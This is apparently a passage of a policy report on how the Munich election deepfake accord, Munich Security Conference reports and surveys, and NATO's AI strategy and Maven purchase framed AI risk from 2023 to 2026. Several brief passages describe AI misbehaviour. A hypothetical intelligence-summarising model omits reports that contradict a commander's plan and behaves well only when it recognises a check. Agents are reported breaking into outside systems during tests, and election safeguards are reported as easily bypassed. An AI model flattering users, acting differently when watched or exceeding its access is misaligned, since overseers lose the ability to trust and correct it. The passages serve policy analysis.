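Kapoor and Narayanan argue that deepfakes were a minor problem in the 2024 elections. If they are right, even perfect compliance with the accord would have mattered little. They took all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world that year, sorted them by whether the maker intended to deceive, and estimated what the deceptive ones would have cost to produce without AI.

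Half of the cases, 39, involved no deceptive intent. Some were parodies, and in others candidates used AI openly. One Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, typed messages that a clone of his voice read to voters. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of these they seemed to be trying to improve their material rather than mislead anyone. The other 39 cases were deceptive, including four financial scams. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that imitating any of these with actors, photo editors or voice impersonators would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

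The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found that misinformation about the US election used cheap fakes, made without AI, seven times as often as it used AI. In India, somebody took a video in which the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi predicted that his opponent would not win, and cut out the word "not". Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply. People readily believe and share false stories that suit their existing views, even when the fakes are crude, and a more polished fake will rarely persuade anyone else.

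Other counts are higher but still small. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank, listed 133 election deepfakes over a slightly longer period. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* reports that the International Panel on the Information Environment found 215 instances of deepfake election disinformation across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. CIVICUS also cites Meta's figure that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms. Meta had signed the accord and had an interest in a low number, but the figure agrees with the other evidence.

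One list is nearly three times as long as another, which suggests that nobody has a complete record. Researchers can count only the fakes that somebody noticed, and they will miss many that circulated in private messages. The counts also don't measure how many people saw each fake, or what Kapoor and Narayanan call the liar's dividend, the chance for powerful people to dismiss genuine recordings as AI fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before 2024 that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they were checking their own forecast, though they published the data. Still, the counts would be badly misleading only if journalists, fact-checkers and rival campaigns had all missed a great many effective fakes, which seems unlikely.

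None of this shows that the accord worked, because makers of political content had their own reasons for restraint. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators tend to make their use of AI obvious or flattering to limit legal and reputational risks. If so, the fear of being sued or embarrassed probably did more than watermarks to keep deceptive fakes rare. The finding also gives some support to the part of the accord about spotting fakes, because creators have more to fear when platforms and the public are good at it.

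### Elections after the accord ran out

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows more about the safeguards than about how many fakes voters saw. Just Security reported that independent researchers found a Russian-linked network of websites carrying AI-generated disinformation before Germany's February 2025 election. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which runs the party's Senate campaigns, released AI-generated videos of a sitting senator and a Senate candidate. Deciding how to respond "appropriately" is much harder for a platform when the videos come from one of the two main American parties than when they come from a foreign intelligence service.

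Before the midterm elections of November 2026, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center and David Evan Harris tested six popular AI models and found that people could easily get around the models' election safeguards (*The Second AI Election*, 2026). The accord let companies choose their safeguards, so the weakness is not a breach, but it does suggest that the goal of prevention remained far off.

Voters were also beginning to ask chatbots how to vote, and the accord did not cover text answers. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) assessed six leading models on, among other things, whether they gave accurate and current answers about eligibility and voting procedures. American voting rules differ between states and often between counties, and they change from one election to the next. Someone given a wrong answer could lose their vote even though nobody meant to deceive them.

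The signatories appear never to have renewed the accord. The Munich organisers held a discussion in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024 and a roundtable of 25 people at the next conference in February 2025, but neither produced a new text. In June 2026, 24 civil society groups asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord's measures for future elections. They complained in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026) that several platforms had cut back their election programmes in the previous 18 months and now relied on user-written notes instead of professional fact-checkers. In August, 18 members of Congress wrote to Meta about its own cutbacks, according to Congressman Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta's Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026).

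Separate company policies replaced the accord. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* describes several of them. Anthropic tested whether its models would help with illegitimate election work, including running a campaign autonomously. Google pointed to its rules against deception in search and advertising. By election day the leading AI companies had also opened election "war rooms", which Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, calls an old playbook. These policies can be more detailed than anything 27 companies would sign together, but a company can change its own policy at any time. A fake made with one company's model also usually spreads on another company's platform, which was the best argument for a joint text.

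In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner wrote to 17 companies, eight of which, including Midjourney, Canva and Reddit, are not listed as signatories of the accord. *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026) sets out his requests, which are much more specific than the accord. He wanted prominent visible watermarks, channels through which journalists could quickly check a suspect recording, a public database of election content that broke platform rules, and active searches for impersonation campaigns with prompt warnings to the victims. He also asked AI companies to require the same labelling from any business that resells their tools, which would have closed much of the accord's gap on business software. Companies were as free to ignore these requests as they were to ignore the accord.

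By October 2026, Warner had lost patience with the companies. On the 20th, senior Democrats in Congress warned companies of "backsliding" on election security (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*). The next day, Warner told reporters that he had sent "a fairly testy letter" to 25 large technology companies about their promise to take down or clearly label AI election fakes, and said, "They have hugely failed at this" (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*). If he meant the promises made at Munich, he was holding the companies to more than they had signed, almost two years after the accord had lapsed. He was also two weeks from his own re-election vote. His frustration is still informative because he had been one of the accord's most persistent supporters.

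### Publicity or a baseline?

Sceptics argue that the companies gained good publicity for promising very little. The Brennan Center called the pledges "entirely unenforceable" in 2024. A year later it concluded that, because the accord required no reporting, many companies had enjoyed the goodwill of signing without having to account for what they did next. The accord's wording supports this criticism, since several commitments begin with words like "continuing" or "supporting", and a company that was already funding watermarking research could sign without changing anything.

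Defenders of the accord can point out that the companies agreed on a text within weeks of the New Hampshire call and before most of the year's elections, which no legislature could have done across 40 countries. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said at the launch that the work was "bigger than any one company" and that he hoped the accord would be a meaningful step, according to the Munich Security Conference (2024). Věra Jourová of the European Commission said that Brussels would insist on full compliance with its rules and also support the companies' voluntary efforts. Even in March 2026, Warner counted the accord among "some of the only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media, though he called it imperfect and no substitute for federal legislation.

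The strongest evidence in the accord's defence comes from its critics' own work. Warner and the Brennan Center could question the companies in detail because the companies had signed up to eight specific commitments. Most of them answered Warner, although the accord gave him no power to make them. The commitments also made it easier to see that X's reply was empty. The accord was therefore more than publicity, but it fell short of a lasting baseline because platforms were free to cut their election programmes as soon as the year was over.

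### Why the Munich accord dealt with misuse

The accord attributes the harm to people who use AI to deceive. The companies wrote of "intentional and undisclosed" deception, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that "AI didn't create election deception" but must not help it to flourish. The accord addressed only misuse, whereas governments at Bletchley three and a half months earlier had named both misuse and loss of control as possible causes of catastrophe.

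Nobody quoted at the launch explained the choice of election deepfakes, but the audience was probably a factor. Many politicians attend the Munich conference, and election deepfakes copy politicians' faces and voices. Even a minister who had never thought about misaligned AI could easily imagine a fake recording of himself appearing a few days before a vote. Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the Greek prime minister, called the danger "a real threat".

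The subject also suited the companies. The remedies for dishonest use are to label content, detect fakes and educate voters, which cost much less than the outside testing or slower development that a dangerous model may require. They also leave a company free to build and sell more capable models. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, was open about this interest, saying that "digital abuse" must not threaten AI's "generational opportunity" for the economy and science.

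Another, less cynical explanation is that companies sign agreements more easily when they know how to carry them out. Watermarks and standards for signed metadata already existed for use against deepfakes, though they were imperfect. In early 2024 no comparable product could detect whether a model was pursuing aims that its developers had not intended.

AI companies have also signed a text about more than misuse. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on the safety of frontier models with President Donald Trump in Washington on 29 September 2026. By then, companies had disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI had pledged to slow development. The US government also had the power to regulate the companies, whereas the Munich organisers could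 offer them publicity but could not demand anything in return.

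## The Munich Security Conference, 2023 to 2026

The election accord shows what companies were willing to promise at Munich. The organisers' own view of AI is easier to find in the Munich Security Report, which they publish shortly before each February meeting, and in the debates and speakers they choose. The report includes the Munich Security Index, a yearly survey of what people in 11 or 12 countries fear.

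### Digital rules in 2023, an AI race in 2024

AI was not a main topic of the 2023 report, which covered human rights, infrastructure, development, energy and nuclear security, according to the Munich Security Conference's *Launch of the Munich Security Report 2023* (2023). The conference met that February, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, used a debate there on a "rules-based digital order" to warn about privacy, saying that people did not even know they were "on a market" while others sold their data.

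A year later, the Munich Security Conference's report had a chapter on technology, Jintro Pauly's *Disconnecting the Gordian Node*. Pauly describes technological progress as "a race for geopolitical dominance" and expects AI to be a key source of state power for decades, partly because it can analyse data for armed forces at superhuman speed. An AI system had beaten a US Air Force pilot in simulated air combat in 2020. In war games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, swarms of AI-guided drones had been essential to the island's defence.

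Pauly could not say who was ahead in AI. Chinese institutions produced 40 percent of the world's journal articles on AI in 2021, and American ones produced 10 percent. But in 2022 investors funded 542 new AI companies in the United States, 160 in China, and 293 in the EU and Britain together. These figures are a poor measure of frontier AI, because only a few companies build the most capable models.

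In the chapter, Pauly also warns that an unregulated race would be dangerous. Pauly lists realistic fake videos, biased recruitment software, chatbots that could explain how to make chemical weapons, and AI weapons that act unpredictably or commit war crimes for which nobody is clearly accountable. Pauly argues that policymakers who focus on winning the race may underestimate these problems, and that countries have a "moral imperative" to cooperate on AI rules, even with rivals. The chapter welcomes the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and the Bletchley declaration as first steps.

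Most of the harms on this list come from misuse or poor engineering. The unpredictable weapons come closest to loss of control, but Pauly worries that a model could malfunction with fatal results, not that it could resist correction. Pauly notes that rivals had supported the Bletchley declaration but doesn't mention its warning about control.

The case for cooperation is also much less detailed than the account of the race. On computer chips, Pauly gives governments practical advice, such as finding sources of gallium and germanium outside China before Beijing can use its exports as a weapon. On AI, Pauly does not suggest what rivals should agree on or why they would keep their word. Pauly also expects Western export controls on chips to slow China's AI progress, and those controls give Beijing a reason to distrust Western proposals. The appeal to rivals may partly reflect the theme of the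 whole report, titled *Lose-Lose?*. The organisers meant it to persuade leaders to revive "positive-sum cooperation" generally, according to the Munich Security Conference's *Annual Report 2024*.

### Vance's speeches and the renamed institutes in 2025

*Munich Security Report 2025* (Bunde, Eisentraut and Schütte, 2025) no longer had a chapter on technology. Its chapters instead covered individual countries or powers, including the United States, China, the European Union, Russia, India and Japan.

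The US vice-president, J.D. Vance, set out the new American position on AI at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned European governments against excessive regulation. Three days later, at the Munich conference, he spoke mainly about free speech and elections in Europe, and said the threat to Europe that worried him most came from within, not from Russia or China. In both speeches he presented European rules as a danger, first to the AI industry and then to free expression.

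In the same week, Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, became the AI Security Institute. Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change at the Munich conference on the day Vance spoke there, although *Munich in the Age of AI* (Xiao, 2026) says it happened "quietly". The government said that the institute would focus on serious risks, and its examples were all of people using AI to do harm: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

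A few months later the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Xiao, its new emphasis was on national security risks and on preventing "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation overseas.

Xiao concludes that governments' concern had shifted from technical hazards to threats to national security. This fairly describes how they talked, but the British institute kept working on misalignment under its new name and in July 2025 launched a fund of about £15 million for research on it. The renaming is therefore better evidence of which arguments ministers thought would persuade people than of what the institute's researchers did.

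### European leaders and technological autonomy in 2026

The Munich Security Conference's report *Under Destruction* (2026) named the US administration as the most prominent force breaking up the international order that America had led since 1945. The report had no technology chapter, but several European leaders extended the argument to technology in their speeches.

According to Xiao, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said Europe must depend less on outside powers for defence, energy and digital technology. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, called for more self-reliance in defence, industry and technology. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, wanted a "Europe First" approach to key industries, including AI. AI may have been a smaller part of these discussions than Xiao suggests. Bostenaru (2026), in *Munich Security Conference 2026*, also reports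 calls for self-sufficiency but describes talks about joint arms purchases and Europe's fragmented defence markets.

Xiao gives four reasons for the change. Europe relies on American companies for advanced chips, cloud computing and large AI models. Governments now treat data centres and mineral supplies as matters of national security, so dependence on others looks like a weakness. Vance's Munich speech had made Europeans less sure of the alliance. The Trump administration also works closely with large technology companies, which the EU has long distrusted. In late January 2026, the European Parliament asked the Commission, in a non-binding resolution, to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers of chips, cloud services, software and AI.

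The autonomy argument does not fit neatly into any of the four framings. It is closest to competition, because the danger is another country's lead in AI and the remedy is to build more at home. But the leading country is an ally, and the fear is that it could cut Europe off or dictate terms, not that it would attack. In principle, autonomy could help with misalignment, since a government with its own computing power and experts would depend less on American companies to test a model. It could also add competitors to the race. None of the speeches Xiao describes deals with either possibility.

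### Misuse and deterrence at the 2026 side events

Outside institutions help to run the side events at Munich, so these events are better evidence of what specialists want to discuss than of the organisers' priorities.

Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, attended several side events on AI governance between 10 and 13 February 2026. In *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference*, Jiang (2026) reports that the European and American experts there agreed to a notable extent about the main danger. They feared that non-state actors would use advanced AI to carry out cyberattacks or terrorism, or to obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. They were especially worried about open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and which developers cannot take back once released.

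Jiang concedes that some Chinese developers had released models without publishing safety evaluations, which put Chinese participants at a disadvantage in these debates. As a Chinese academic, Jiang has little reason to invent this, so the rest of the account is more believable.

The experts proposed special channels for governments to contact each other in an AI crisis, and arrangements for companies to disclose or share information about incidents. People had suggested similar measures at the Bletchley summit, but Jiang thought the existing arrangements might not be working as well as expected, and that changes in American policy had made their future uncertain. Nobody had settled who should lead the response to a crisis, who should receive reports, how quickly they should arrive or what they should contain.

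These questions would be even harder to answer if the AI system itself were the problem. When terrorists misuse a model, governments have a common enemy and can warn each other without embarrassment. If a company lost control of its model, its government would have to tell rivals about a failure at home, perhaps while the model was still running and before anyone understood what went wrong. A channel for reporting misuse would still be useful, because the first signs of an incident may not show whether a person or a model is responsible. But governments would have to agree beforehand to report their own failures too.

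On 13 February, the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) at the Technical University of Munich and Amerikahaus, a cultural centre in the city, held a separate side event about deterrence. In IEAI's (2026) account of the discussion, the moderators asked whether AI changes deterrence fundamentally or only speeds up existing trends. Lauren Kahn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that AI complicates deterrence because the systems are opaque, people trust their output too readily, and both problems create new ways for a conflict to escalate. David Barnes, a retired US Army brigadier general, doubted that people could follow events well enough to intervene when systems operate at machine speed.

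Maryna Tymchenko, of the company Blue Arrow Defense, said that soldiers at the front strongly resist fully autonomous lethal weapons, though AI already helps them navigate and identify targets. She warned that their enemies might not show the same restraint. Several speakers also objected to comparing AI to nuclear weapons, partly because AI is much harder to verify.

The panel mostly used the escalation framing, along with the demand for human control of force. Barnes came closest to misalignment when he said that AI must stay aligned with the mission and under human oversight. Officers already have a related idea in "commander's intent", the purpose behind an order, which subordinates should serve even when the plan fails. A misaligned system would follow its orders in a way that defeated that purpose, or would pursue a different one. IEAI does not report any panel discussion of how a system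 might come to do this. Kahn argued that because people design and deploy AI systems, policymakers should concentrate on specific weaknesses such as accidents, misread outputs and uneven adoption. That advice is sensible for existing military software, but it does not help much with models whose developers train them instead of specifying their behaviour line by line, and may not know what aims the models have learned.

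### Loss of control and the main stage

There is no good evidence that any main-stage session at Munich between 2023 and 2026 discussed loss of control over AI. Pauly's chapter does not cover it. Vance had dismissed the emphasis on AI safety in general before he arrived in 2025, and European leaders talked about dependence in 2026. The summary of the 2024 debates in the conference's annual report describes discussions of Ukraine, Gaza, American isolationism and Western double standards, but not of AI.

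However, that summary is weak evidence that nobody discussed losing control of AI. It condenses about 60 sessions into a few paragraphs and leaves out even the election accord, which was news at the time. A minister who worried about losing control of AI might also prefer to say so at one of the off-the-record roundtables. There may have been a main-stage discussion, but if so, the organisers left it out of their account of the conference.

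### Xiao's account of safety, security and sovereignty

Xiao divides these years into three stages. In 2024 the United States and Europe shared a concern for AI safety, in 2025 they talked about security instead, and in 2026 Europe turned to sovereignty.

The first stage does not match what the organisers published. As Xiao says, governments set up safety institutes and coordinated their testing after Bletchley. But the technology chapter of the 2024 report was mostly about rivalry, and Pauly wrote that the EU and the United States had "diverging approaches" to governing technology. The best-known AI text from Munich that year, the election accord, was about misuse.

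The renaming of the institutes supports Xiao's second stage, although work on misalignment continued in London. On the third stage, European leaders probably did speak more openly about autonomy in 2026, but the policy was older. Pauly had already described an EU law that put 43 billion dollars into the chip industry, partly to reduce Europe's dependence on others. Jiang's account of the 2026 side events also shows Europeans and Americans still working together on misuse, which fits the first two stages better than the third.

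Xiao's essay presents the American renaming as a turn away from safety, but it also lists "preventing loss of control" among the usual concerns of American debates about AI security. If that is right, at least some specialists were still concerned about loss of control after the renaming.

Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and China would benefit from a Europe that relied less on the United States. Jiang reports from a dinner in Munich that some European experts thought it might be time to engage more directly with China. This does not necessarily make either scholar wrong. The speeches were public, and Xiao says that autonomy does not mean breaking with Washington. But an American or European writer might have put less weight on the division between the allies and more on their shared fear of misuse. The three stages describe a change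 in official language fairly well, but they do not describe well what people at Munich feared, because competition and misuse were both prominent before and after 2025.

### AI in the Munich Security Index

The organisers and the consultancy Kekst CNC have surveyed public fears since 2021. They question about 1,000 people in each of the G7 countries and in each of Brazil, India, China and South Africa (which they call "BICS"). They also polled Ukraine in 2022 and 2023. The polls use online panels, with quotas to make the samples representative, and have a margin of error of about 3 percent. The organisers advise caution about the Chinese results, since people in autocracies may not feel free to answer honestly.

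Respondents assess how great each risk to their country is overall, whether it will grow in the next year, how much damage it would do, how soon it might happen and how well prepared the country is. The pollsters put the answers on a scale from 0 to 10, with poor preparation counting as a higher risk. They add the five averages and double the total to get a score out of 100. Infosecurity Magazine's *Munich Security Conference* (2026) mistook these scores for percentages. Germany's score for cyberattacks was 75, but the article reported that 75 percent of Germans considered them one of the most serious risks.

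One of the risks is "autonomous robots/artificial intelligence". Its rank has risen since 2021, though not steadily.

| Edition | When people answered | Rank in the G7 | Rank in the BICS countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | November 2021 | 29th of 31 | 23rd of 31 |
| 2023 | October–November 2022 | Near the bottom of 32 (all countries together) | No separate figure |
| 2024 | October–November 2023 | 21st of 32 | 21st of 32 |
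| 2025 | November 2024 | 22nd of 33 | 17th of 33 |
| 2026 | November 2025 | 17th of 32 | 18th of 32 |

The timing of the polls probably explains why fear of AI jumped in the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2024*. Interviewing for the *Munich Security Index 2023* ended in most countries on 7 November 2022, about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the next poll, people had had almost a year to hear about chatbots, and only the fear of radical Islamic terrorism rose more than the fear of AI.

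The rise was particularly steep in Britain, where AI climbed 15 places to 15th, according to Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2024* (2024). News coverage of the Bletchley summit, held in Britain during the polling, may have contributed. Growing anxiety about AI was one of the six themes in Kekst CNC's summary, under the heading "Robots on the rise". The conference organisers did not mention AI in their own commentary on the results that year, or in the other three editions from 2023 to 2026.

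The later figures are harder to interpret. In the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2025* (2025), AI fell one place in the G7 and rose four in the BICS countries. In the *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026), it rose five places in the G7, but people in most countries rated most risks as less serious than the year before. AI may have moved up partly because concern about other risks fell.

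Even 17th place could understate public concern about AI misuse. In the G7 in 2026, cyberattacks ranked first and disinformation third, and AI can make both worse. Respondents who fear AI-written malware or deepfakes may express that fear by scoring those risks highly. The AI item combines robots with software and does not record what people think could go wrong, so the same high score might come from someone worried about armed drones, lost jobs or a model that escapes its developers' control.

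The scoring also lowers the scores of dangers that seem far off. A respondent who expects AI to cause a catastrophe in about 30 years can give it 10 out of 10 for damage. But "in the next 30 years" is the sixth of eight options on the timing question and, if the pollsters space the options evenly, scores only about 3 out of 10, compared with about 7 for "in the next five years". Timing and damage count equally, so a public that thought loss of control would be disastrous but distant could still rank AI below a trade war.

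## NATO summits and the alliance's AI strategy

Every ally must consent to a NATO declaration, whereas a politician at the Munich Security Conference speaks for one government. In the four declarations they issued between 2023 and 2026, NATO's leaders never mentioned a danger from AI systems themselves. They named AI once in each of three declarations and left it out of the fourth.

### AI in four summit declarations

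NATO's *Vilnius Summit Communiqué* (2023) discusses AI in a paragraph on "emerging and disruptive technologies", which also include quantum technologies and biotechnology. It calls these technologies "key arenas of global competition", says that rivals are investing heavily in them, and promises to keep the alliance's technological edge. It also commits the alliance to principles of responsible use. Elsewhere, it lists the "malicious use" of such technologies among the threats to allies.

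At the Washington summit a year later, NATO (2024) promised to implement a revised AI strategy and "further promote principles of responsible use", again to maintain its technological edge. *The Hague Summit Declaration* (NATO, 2025) pledged only to "harness emerging technology".

NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) mentioned AI again. The leaders wrote that they were developing a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models", but did not say which models or what they would be used for. The same paragraph commits them to "maintaining our combat advantage", so competition is the closest it comes to a framing for AI, though the leaders did not name a rival or a danger in connection with it.

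| Summit | Length | Mentions of AI | Operative words | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vilnius, 2023 | 90 points | 1 | "recently agreed strategies on Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy" | Competition, with some misuse |
| Washington, 2024 | Nearly 40 points | 1 | "implement our revised Artificial Intelligence Strategy" | Competition |
| The Hague, 2025 | 5 points | 0 | "harness emerging technology" | None |
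| Ankara, 2026 | 6 points | 1 | "adopting powerful AI models" | Competition, by implication |

AI was more prominent in the 2026 Ankara declaration than a count of its mentions suggests. The declaration is fewer than 500 words long, compared with more than 10,000 for the Vilnius communiqué, so the leaders had room for very few subjects and chose AI as one of them.

The short texts also do not mention responsible use, which appears in both long ones, but this is only weak evidence that the allies had lost interest in it. The short texts omit China too, although the leaders had criticised it at length in 2023 and 2024 and were presumably still worried about it. According to *NATO summit in The Hague* (2025), by the Polish think tank OSW, NATO kept the 2025 meeting and its declaration minimal to avoid disputes between the Trump administration and the other allies.

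Brevity alone doesn't explain why the Ankara sentence leaves out "responsibly", which would have added only one word. Either nobody thought of including it or somebody would have objected, and the second explanation is plausible given how far American policy had moved by then.

### The six principles of 2021

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. In the public summary, NATO said AI offered an opportunity to strengthen the alliance's technological edge but would also "escalate the speed of the threats we face". The allies wanted to set an example of responsible use, adopt AI faster, protect their own AI, and guard against malicious use by states and other groups.

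They committed themselves to six principles, which they regarded as a baseline for military AI:

- **Lawfulness:** Allies develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law where it applies.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** People apply appropriate judgement and care, and a human is clearly responsible.
- **Explainability and traceability:** People can understand an application well enough for its purpose, and can review its sources and procedures.
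- **Reliability:** Each application has explicit, well-defined uses, and allies test its safety, security and robustness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
- **Governability:** People use an application for its intended functions, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.
- **Bias mitigation:** Allies take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data.

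### Governability and general-purpose models

NATO's governability principle comes closest to addressing loss of control, because it deals with harm from the system's own behaviour rather than from an enemy. The United States used nearly the same wording in measure J of its 2023 political declaration.

The allies probably did not have general-purpose models in mind. They said the principles apply to "all types of AI applications", so large language models are covered. But the phrases "intended functions" and "well-defined use cases" suit software that does one job, such as spotting tanks in aerial photographs. Like measure H of the American declaration, they fit general-purpose models badly, because people value such models for not having one fixed use.

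Suppose a headquarters uses a language model to summarise intelligence reports, and the model has learned in training that readers prefer summaries that agree with them. It starts leaving out reports that cast doubt on the commander's plan. Nobody intended this, so the governability principle covers it. However, each summary looks good on its own, and staff would discover the problem only by regularly comparing summaries with the original reports, which is the work the model was supposed to save them. The principle gives officers a reason to insist on such checks, but it does not specify how many to make or what to do when the model is behaving well because it has recognised a check.

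### What NATO changed in 2024

NATO released a revised AI strategy on 10 July 2024, the day of the Washington declaration. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and computer code, had become a "top priority", according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). NATO again published only a summary.

In the summary of its revised AI strategy, NATO called it "vital" to use the new technologies, where applicable, as soon as possible. It also distinguished narrow AI from "frontier or foundation AI models", which can do many complex tasks, and recognised that the risks differ. But it left its six principles of responsible use unchanged and did not explain how to apply a rule about intended functions to a model that has so many functions.

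The additions on adversaries were more specific. In 2021 the allies had worried that enemies would exploit flaws in allied AI, or spread disinformation to make the public distrust its military use. In the revision they treated AI-made disinformation as a threat in itself, which could affect elections, divide the alliance and demoralise troops in wartime. NATO (2024) announced that the strategy identified AI-enabled disinformation, information operations and gender-based violence as concerns for the first time. Five months earlier, the technology companies at Munich had also framed the risk as one of misuse.

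NATO also made more ambitious plans for testing. In 2021 the allies said that national test centres "could support" NATO's work on AI and that NATO's own test centres would develop best practices. In 2024 they planned an alliance-wide system for testing and validating AI, using centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's programme for defence start-ups. They wanted to adopt generative AI as soon as possible, but admitted that NATO needed a better understanding of which skilled testers, certification services and AI safety bodies were available.

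One sentence in the revision might refer to misalignment: "Safety concerns arising from emerging AI technologies are significant, particularly for military use." But the allies did not say what the concerns were. They put the sentence in a section about adversaries, followed it with a promise to promote international norms, and then turned to disinformation. Readers who already worry about loss of control can take the sentence to refer to it, but the wording does not require that reading.

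### The review board

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is responsible for turning the principles into practice. Each ally nominates one member, who may come from government, universities, companies or civil society. NATO lists the board's main products as practical toolkits and a certification standard for responsible AI.

The board has more influence over NATO's own staff than over national armed forces. People who run AI projects inside NATO's institutions must periodically assess whether they are following the principles, and those institutions must comply with the certification standard once the board issues it. Allies can use the board's work at home if they wish. Since NATO relies mostly on its members' forces, applying the board's work is voluntary for much of the military AI in the alliance.

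Self-assessment has a weakness, because the project leader who wants to put a system into service also judges whether it is ready. The board intends the planned certificate to be a "process standard", which normally means that an assessor checks whether people followed the right steps, such as documenting the data and defining the use. Those steps prevent many ordinary failures, but developers can follow all of them and still produce a model that has learned the wrong lesson, like the agent that ran to the coin's usual place.

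NATO also told the board not to create "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance". A board member who proposes a slow and expensive test must therefore first show that it is necessary. This is difficult when the test is for misalignment, because the evidence would have to come from the test itself.

### Buying Maven in six months

NATO's best-known AI purchase is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. NATO's communications and information agency (NCIA) finalised the deal on 25 March 2025, according to its *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The customer was Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations.

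Maven gathers data from satellites, intelligence reports and other sources, and analyses it for commanders using large language models and other AI. AIN's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that 20 to 50 soldiers can use it to do analysis that would otherwise take hundreds or thousands. NATO did not disclose the price.

A representative of SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Belgium, told Janes (2025) that the allies had agreed to buy Maven from Palantir without considering other suppliers and had completed the purchase in six months, one of the fastest in NATO's history. The representative added that the software was already "active and proven" across nine NATO countries. This is evidence that Maven works under pressure, but weaker evidence that it is free of unintended behaviour, which users may not notice, especially in software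 that is new to them.

In August 2025 the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which directs NATO exercises from Norway, began training its staff on Maven, which it called the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting. By March 2026 Maven was running at SHAPE and at a command in the Netherlands. Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of a third headquarters that was about to receive it, told Janes (2026), "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." He was talking about its benefits, but if NATO is still learning what Maven can do, it probably knows even less about how Maven can fail.

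Maven reached initial operating capability, the first stage of official readiness, in 2026. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reported at the end of November that everyone in Allied Command Operations could use it and that NATO expected to extend it to the whole organisation. The article compares Maven to a smartphone because users can add any number of apps from various sources.

That flexibility makes the reliability principle harder to apply. Each new app changes what the system does, so a test of the version NATO bought in 2025 is little evidence of how reliable an app added in 2027 will be. NATO could solve this by testing and approving every app separately, but it would lose some of the speed for which it chose Maven.

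Maven also makes governability harder to apply. A commander can switch off a malfunctioning drone and lose only that drone. But if a headquarters has come to rely on Maven and 50 people for work that once took hundreds, switching Maven off in a crisis could leave the headquarters unable to follow the battle, so the commander might not dare to do it. Bengio and colleagues would call this passive loss of control, and it could develop even if Maven always worked as its makers intended.

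*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) recommends that NATO keep backup ways of passing on information and rehearse using them. The Atlantic Council think tank produced the study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. Kunertova also warns that people may lose skills as they delegate more tasks to machines. Backups are expensive and dull to practise, but without them the governability principle offers little protection when it is most needed.

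### Access to American models before Ankara

In the weeks before the Ankara summit, European allies worried more about whether Washington would let them use the most capable AI models than about what those models might do. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit*, drawing on reporting by Politico, describes models that can find and exploit security flaws better than most human specialists. In one government test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours.

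In June 2026 the Trump administration banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most capable models for cyber work, which forced a worldwide shutdown. It lifted the ban on 30 June, after 18 days. The White House also limited OpenAI's latest model to a small group of approved American companies. European governments had been asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it. In June Anthropic widened its access programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

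An official told Politico before the summit that the final text would mention AI and cyber security only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, said that allies avoid formal discussion of subjects on which they have no consensus, and expected them to talk informally instead. The US and the European allies could both support AI adoption. The US State Department wanted every ally to adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities", and the Europeans wanted permission to do so. The allies probably arrived at the four words in the declaration by leaving out the question of who decides which models to trust.

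The dispute was about dependence on an ally, a fear European leaders had expressed at Munich in February. It also affected safety, though nobody quoted in the article made the connection. A government cannot test a model it is not allowed to run, so an ally partway through a long evaluation in June would have had to stop.

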